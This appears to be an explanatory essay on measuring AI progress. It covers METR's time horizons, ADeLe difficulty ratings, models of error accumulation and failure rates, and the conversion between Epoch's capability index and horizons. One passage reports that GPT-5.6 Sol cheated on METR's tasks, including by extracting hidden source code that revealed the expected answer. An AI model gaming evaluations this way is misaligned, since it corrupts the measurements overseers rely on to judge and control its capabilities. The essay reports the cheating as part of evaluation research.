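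Zhou and colleagues claim a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. Their rule of thumb doesn't support this, because it defines level 1 as the level everyone can manage, which leaves level 0 with no meaning as a share of people. At best, the rule gives equal steps, where a tenth as many people succeed at each level as at the one below. Even the equal steps are only a design goal, because the ratings come from written descriptions and nobody counted how many people could answer the questions.

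ADeLe does predict success well. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 50%. The average across models was 84% for familiar kinds of task, 81% for new tasks and 75% for new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions matched the first figure but reached only 79% on new tasks and fell much further on new benchmarks.

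These results support the order of the levels but not their spacing. The program is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that use only whether a rating is above or below a cut-off, so relabelling levels 1 to 5 as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would not change its predictions.

The top of the scale is also poorly tested. Few questions in the set reach level 5, and the strongest of the 15 models, all from January 2025 or earlier, answered many of those correctly. Some ability estimates are therefore above 5, beyond the levels in the data. Zhou and colleagues calculate them by fitting a logistic curve, giving half the weight in the fit to an assumption that every model would score 0% at level 20. The distances for the most capable models therefore again depend on the choice of curve.

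## What does a task time horizon measure?

ADeLe uses a language model to judge how demanding a question is. Researchers can also measure difficulty by timing people doing the task. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, bases its time horizon on such timings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR finds the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time.

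### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes a person a few seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run much faster on graphics chips takes 8 hours. A program scores every result, which limits the suite to tasks that can be scored automatically.

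Skilled professionals with about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at roughly human performance. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

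*P* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

*t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and β is the model's slope. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. β averages about 0.6 on these tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with that slope and a 2-hour horizon would do as follows.

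| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

This curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons, and that both grew at almost the same rate.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across tasks that a model always completes, tasks it never completes and tasks it completes some of the time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Running the model again therefore helps with only some of its failures.

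### An ability score in units of working time

METR's formula is an item response model in which the logarithm of the horizon is the AI model's ability and the logarithm of the human time is the task's difficulty. The ECI estimates difficulties from AI models' results, whereas METR sets them in advance from human times. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change older models' horizons, though adding new tasks does.

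Fixing the difficulties also gives the scale a unit of ability that people understand, one doubling of human working time. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling is worth about 104 Elo points against a task of any given length. The odds of success can also be written as (*h*/*t*)^0.87, so the horizon itself is close to playing strength in the Bradley–Terry model, and its logarithm corresponds to the Elo rating.

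Each AI model has its own slope, whereas in the ECI each test does, so which of two models has the longer horizon can depend on the success rate. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.5, and another has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.8. The second model has the longer 80% horizon, at 54 minutes compared with 35 minutes for the first.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks. But Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for models. An unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single value.

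### The series and its versions

METR has changed its tasks more than once, so horizons from different versions shouldn't be plotted on one curve. The 2025 paper found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's doubling times for both versions as of that month.

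| Period | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with first-suite values for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress since 2023 looks faster on the new suite because estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for recent ones. The original GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

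On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. That is a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day figure by only a few days.

The next table lists the three sets of values separately. The values after the correction are rounded. They come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and, for Claude Mythos Preview, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

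| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | | | at least 16 h |

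METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

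A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than January's 89 days. But the tasks have changed again, so the difference isn't evidence that progress has slowed.

The models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

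### Where the tasks run out

The formula allows a horizon of any length, but METR can only measure it well if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails. METR was running out of such tasks by early 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and since May METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above that length are unreliable.

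If an estimate used only those five tasks, passing three instead of two would raise the success rate from 40% to 60% and, with a slope of 0.6, make the horizon about two and a half times as long. In practice the fit uses all the tasks, but the shorter ones provide little information about where a very capable model starts to fail.

Time horizon estimates can have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was extremely noisy. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact. For Mythos Preview, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

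Cheating makes the top of the scale even less certain. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated horizon is shorter if METR counts cheating runs as failures than if it counts them as successes. The Decoder reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how these runs were treated.

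The higher figure is at least 24 times the lower, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the values reliable, though it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

A suite can also run out of hard tasks at much shorter task lengths. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning first. Astra came close to the top of that suite, and its estimated horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

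Adding longer tasks raises the ceiling, but timing people on them is expensive. In January, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on only five tasks, one of which was to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, a measure with no pass mark that METR proposed in July. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. It estimated that human work in the contest cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The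 measure doesn't need ever longer tasks, because almost any budget can be spent on a single open-ended problem. But the estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and all the results come from one contest.

### How to read a horizon

Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, lists common misreadings in a note METR published in January 2026. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human labour, not to how long the model works alone. AI models usually take much less time than people to finish the tasks they can do.

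A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over any task shorter than two hours. Some work isn't worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The critic Gary Marcus similarly argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart with a 50% success threshold doesn't address reliability at all, and that the task suite still leaves plenty of room for improvement if models must succeed 80% or 95% of the time.

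METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown about as fast as the 50% ones. As Marcus expects, they are much shorter, at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, and the suite has more tasks near that length. But METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't independent. If a model improves only on its longest tasks, the fitted curve can become flatter and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

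Current benchmarks can't measure time horizons at much higher success rates. If the curve in the first table held at those rates, the model with a two-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. Kwa says that estimating a 99% horizon would require a much larger and cleaner benchmark, with about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths and far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's success rate would level off at 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

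Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. In its cross-domain study, METR applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in 2025, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in tests where a model operates a computer through its screen or browser, though they grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. No domain showed clear signs of slower-than-exponential growth.

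Many of these estimates are rough. When only a benchmark's overall score was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce that score. All the evidence except the driving data came from benchmarks, which people tend to build where they expect AI to improve soon.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

On some benchmarks, a time horizon is not a meaningful measure of ability, because task length barely predicts whether a model succeeds. METR found this for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its accuracy would reach 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. That wouldn't mean the model can do 1,000 minutes of human work, because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it.

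A job's fee is not a reliable substitute for its length on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs. Although the fee should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, it had no significant correlation with the success rate of OpenAI's o1, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. In such cases, METR advises against calculating a horizon and prefers to report the percentage solved or the money earned.

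METR can check for this problem by looking at the slope. A slope near zero means that longer tasks are barely harder for the model, and METR drops a benchmark from its main analysis if most models have a slope below 0.25. METR also requires a task to be a single, coherent piece of work. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

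Even when a task's length predicts its difficulty, that length depends on whom METR times. In an experiment with METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, and METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new employee.

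Ignoring failed human attempts also affects the estimated task lengths. In the 2025 paper, 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer kinds of task succeeded, and only those counted. If METR treated a failed four-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than four hours, its length estimates for many tasks would rise, and so would the models' horizons. Kwa defends the choice by arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

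Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers on contrived tasks, and concludes that the results say almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR's estimate of the trend is easier to defend than its estimate of the horizon's level. If every task's true length were half of METR's figure, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", which covers features such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones.

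An error that affects only the long tasks would distort the estimated growth rate more. Suppose horizons appear to grow from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, but the longest tasks really take half as long as METR thinks. The true growth is then from 1 hour to 4 hours, and the doubling time is six months instead of four. The same error would have little effect on the trend since 2019, because it would remove only one of almost 15 doublings, from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 16 hours. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no human timings.

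### Horizons on real work

Data from inside AI companies provide a harder test of time horizons based on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that AI agents reach 80% success only on research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam accepts that some gap was likely, because experts often work much faster than METR's contractors, but points out that earlier estimates put that gap at tenfold at most.

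The large ratios compare real work with extrapolations. METR hadn't measured the models concerned, so Naam's comparison figures are horizons converted from capability-index scores. METR's chart gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but the two figures describe different models.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can turn these rates into rough horizons by placing each range at its geometric midpoint and drawing a straight line through the log-odds. The 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months, not far from METR's pace. The 80% horizon grows only from about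 13 minutes to 16.

The 80% figures are weak evidence on their own because they are extrapolations far below the shorter of the two ranges, but they agree with Naam's finding that growth at 80% was slow. Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If researchers hand over harder kinds of work as the agents improve, success at a given length will rise more slowly than it would on a fixed set of tasks.

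## Is exponential growth in task length a fact about AI or about the unit?

METR's time horizons double every few months, while the ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points a year. These trends are compatible because the logarithm of a steadily doubling horizon rises in a straight line, and METR's formula uses that logarithm as the ability score. Progress that is exponential in hours is therefore linear in doublings, so anyone who claims that AI is improving exponentially needs a reason to measure progress in hours.

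### How small errors limit long tasks

One reason comes from the way mistakes add up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, considers a task made of many steps. A model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and can't repair mistakes, so a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing *H* steps is *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives

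*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 69-step task half the time. When the error rate ε = 1 − *p* is small, ln *p* is close to −ε, so this task length is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, and at 99.5% accuracy the model completes a 138-step task half the time.

The table uses the formula in reverse, to find the accuracy that each length requires.

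| Steps completed half the time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 50% | 70.7% | 84.1% | 91.7% | 95.8% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 20.7 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

A benchmark of one-step questions would show shrinking gains even while the length of task that models could complete kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues accept that returns on single steps diminish, but they think it is an illusion that the models' usefulness is levelling off too, because a model's value may depend on the length of task it can complete.

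Under the formula, the length keeps doubling only if the error rate keeps halving. If errors levelled off at 0.1%, the chain would stop growing at about 690 steps. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute. If compute grew fourfold each year, that would allow one doubling every three and a quarter years, but METR's horizons have doubled every four to seven months. Either compute reduces errors on METR's tasks much faster than that estimate implies, or most of the growth comes from something else, such as better training methods.

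### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues also tested how long models can keep carrying out a simple task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added the number to a running total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed and the sequence of words served as the plan, so the model could fail only in carrying out the steps.

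The main test covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

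The models were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they made more mistakes when they also had to keep track of a total.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, though smaller models had declined. When the record contained errors, even the largest models became less accurate, and accuracy fell further as errors increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

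Self-conditioning breaks the assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently of the earlier ones. It has a limited effect on the formula because *H* counts only the steps before the first mistake, and until then the model has no mistakes of its own to copy. The decline in accuracy that occurs even when all earlier steps are correct does shorten *H*. Self-conditioning matters more in work where a mistake can be repaired, because a model that has made one mistake becomes more likely to make others.

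Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. Real work is harder to test this way because an agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans. Sinha and colleagues therefore regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

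### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's tasks aren't divided into equal steps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time instead. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that the task would take a person, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks.

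If Ord's model is right, the exponential trend describes something about AI, because a horizon that doubles every seven months means the failure rate per minute of human work halves over the same period.

If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the average may combine people of different ability.

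Ord withdrew the claim of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*) for a task of length *t* and a horizon *h*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimate of *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and it was 0.37 for people. The table compares the curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

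| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 92% | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 82% | 74% | 63% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 9% |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

The Weibull and METR's curve are close over most of this range and fit the data about equally well, but they differ greatly at high success rates. The 99% horizon is about 6 seconds on the Weibull, 36 seconds on METR's curve and 104 seconds on the half-life model. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

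The falling failure rate may also be an illusion, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 28% on four-hour tasks and 13% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, from 28% to 8%. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

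Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because the same curve can come from tasks whose failure rates are constant or even rising. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the failure rate is constant, completing a two-hour task twice is as hard as completing a four-hour task of the same kind once. Completing it twice is harder if the rate falls during the task, because the agent has to get through the risky early part twice, and easier if the rate rises.

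Zhao applied this test to METR's runs and found no model with clear signs of a falling rate. The results pointed to a rising rate for the five leading models in the first suite and for nine of ten leading models in the newer suite, but for none of those ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao notes that the pattern could also arise if tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people, even if nothing about the agent changes during a task.

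Experiments that vary the length of the same task avoid this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with nine models and compared three ways that success might decline with length: a constant failure rate, a collapse after some critical length, and a straight-line decline, which implies a failure rate that rises with length. The constant rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and the collapse fitted best in the other eight. None of the three had a failure rate that falls with length, so the study doesn't test Ord's later claim.

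The exact shape of the curve matters less for the trend in horizons. Ord reports that *k* hardly changed as models improved, while the failure rate fell throughout the task. If so, horizons at every success rate grew by the same factor.

### The case for counting doublings

Some critics accept METR's measurements but argue that the exponential comes from the unit. They point out that the share of METR's tasks a model completes rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. We should expect this from METR's method, because the models attempt the same tasks, so two models with the same score get nearly the same ability, and ability is by definition the logarithm of the horizon. The tasks range from a few seconds to more than 16 hours, or roughly 15 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, a model would complete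 another six or seven percent of them each time its horizon doubled. The same progress can therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon or as linear growth in an ordinary test score.

METR measured how long the tasks took people, so it didn't assume the exponential trend. The critics explain the trend by arguing that human working time itself grows exponentially with difficulty. Suppose each extra level of difficulty multiplies the time a programmer needs by ten, so that a typing error takes one minute to fix, a simple bug takes 10 minutes and a bug that involves several files takes 100 minutes. If AI models master one more level every year, their time horizon grows tenfold every year.

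Research on human response times gives this explanation some support. People's times on the same task usually differ by ratios, so a less able person takes some multiple of a more able person's time. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same problems, but few people would call the maintainers 5 to 18 times as capable.

Human time could also grow exponentially because of how work is organised. A hard task often consists of several easier ones, as a book consists of chapters and a chapter of paragraphs. If each task consists of five tasks from the level below, human time and the number of chances to make a mistake both grow fivefold per level. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, a model must then cut its error rate to about a fifth to move up one level. The same improvement in AI therefore appears as a steady climb in levels and an exponential fall in error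 rate.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether doublings of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI models. They analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that it did over most of the range, but that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's linear one did.

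This finding supports the logarithm as a rough scale of ability, but it shows that doublings don't always represent equal gains in ability. A model's horizon could grow several times over between 2 and 30 minutes with little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over time.

The critics also object that measuring capability in hours exaggerates recent progress. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, this 7-hour gain would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. Measured in doublings, the upgrade accounts for 1.3 of the more than 14 since GPT-2, which seems far more reasonable for a new version of the same model.

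The example is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and at 80% success the upgrade added only about 40% as much as all earlier progress. But the general point doesn't depend on these two models, since whenever a quantity doubles, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it. This seems reasonable for the number of transistors on a chip, because a transistor is a clear unit. The same claim about capability conflicts with most people's sense of how much better each new model is. That sense may be wrong, but anyone who treats hours as units of capability needs some evidence that it is.

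### What an hour is worth

Defenders of the hour scale can reply that hours matter even if they don't measure capability. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay people for their time. At $100 an hour, a two-hour job costs $200 and a 16-hour job costs $1,600. So when a model's horizon grows from 2 hours to 16, the longest job it completes half the time becomes eight times as valuable. Measured in dollars, the growth is exponential, and taking logarithms would hide that.

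The reply works for the value of a single job, but the total value of the work a model can do may grow differently. Suppose a firm divides its wage bill equally among jobs that take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hours. Each doubling of the horizon then adds an eighth of the wage bill to the work the model can do, so the total rises linearly with the number of doublings. It would grow exponentially only if the firm spent much more on long jobs than on short ones.

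Kwa also cautions in METR's January note that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can automate. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

### Could a horizon become infinite?

Another argument is that horizons will eventually grow faster than any exponential. A system that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must outpace every exponential before then. Kwa considers this a good argument.

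The formula for chains of steps shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs some of them. If it repairs half, it can complete a chain of about 138 steps half the time. At repair rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the figure rises to 173, 231, 346 and 693 steps, and at 100% there is no limit. Steady improvement in repairing errors therefore makes the horizon grow faster and faster. But the horizon can grow without limit only if the repair rate keeps approaching 100%. If the rate levelled off at 99.9%, the horizon would stop at about 69,000 steps.

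The argument also needs a different definition of the horizon from METR's. People in METR's data completed only about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a system that performed like them would have a 90-minute horizon, which several AI models have already passed. To get an infinite horizon, we have to compare the system with people who eventually succeed, however long the task. Even then, it is unclear what a very long task is. Kwa asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would give a human employee. METR's suite has no tasks that involve working with a person, so we can't use it to find out.

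An AI system also doesn't need an infinite time horizon to match people in practice. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is a little over 12 doublings from 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, ordinary exponential growth would get there in about four years.

Growth can also outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite, a distinction *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes for the growth of AI labour. If the number of doublings completed so far itself doubled every year, the horizon would eventually overtake any exponential curve but would still be finite on every date. So evidence that growth is speeding up is not evidence that it will become infinite, and the argument gives no date for either.

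Forecasts depend heavily on how quickly doubling times change. A 16-hour time horizon that first doubles in four months reaches 80,000 hours after 49 months if doubling times stay constant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 80,000 hours after 29 months and becomes infinite after 40. If each takes 10% longer, it reaches 80,000 hours after 89 months. Kwa reports a similar sensitivity in the model used by AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI milestones. Changing only the parameter for how much harder each doubling is than the last can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

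The existing data can't determine that parameter. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's newer suite. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and found that an exponential fitted more naturally than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. This is only weak evidence against a hyperbola, because one whose date is still far off looks much like an exponential over a few years.

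## Which conclusions survive a change of scale?

Epoch and METR have scored many of the same AI models, so we can convert one scale into the other and see which claims about progress change. Ho and colleagues did this for their ability scores. They picked about 60% of the models in METR's data at random, fitted a straight line from ability, *C*, to the logarithm of the time horizon, *h*, and checked the line on the remaining models. With *h* in minutes, the line is

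*h* = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The fit had an *R*² of 0.85. The table compares the formula's results with METR's measurements on its first suite.

| Model | Ability | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 min | 5.4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

By this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI similarly reports that 5 points roughly matched one doubling when it launched the index. However, the number of points per doubling depends on METR's tasks. GPT-5 is about 24 ECI points above GPT-4. On METR's first suite, the two models were 4.7 doublings apart, or about 5 points per doubling. On Time Horizon 1.1, as of January 2026, they were 5.9 doublings apart, or about 4 points per doubling.

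The conversion is less reliable for single models than for trends. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had an ECI of about 150, but Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long on the first suite and one and a half times as long on the second. For the trend, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives four. METR's doubling time since 2023, on the newer suite, is also about four months.

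### Returns to compute on both scales

Ho and colleagues' other fit relates ability to training compute, *F*, by *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*. Putting this into the formula for the horizon gives

*h* = e^(3.69*b* − 4.58) × *F*^(3.69*k*)

The first factor doesn't depend on compute, so the horizon follows a power law with exponent 3.69*k*. With the average *k* of 0.168, the exponent is 0.62, and ten times the compute gives about 4.2 times the horizon. This is rough arithmetic from two uncertain fits, not a published estimate. The table shows how much the result changes with *k*.

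| Source of *k* | *k* | Exponent | Horizon with ten times the compute | Compute needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 0.62 | 4.2 times | 3.1 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 5.5 times | 2.6 times |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 0.81 | 6.5 times | 2.3 times |

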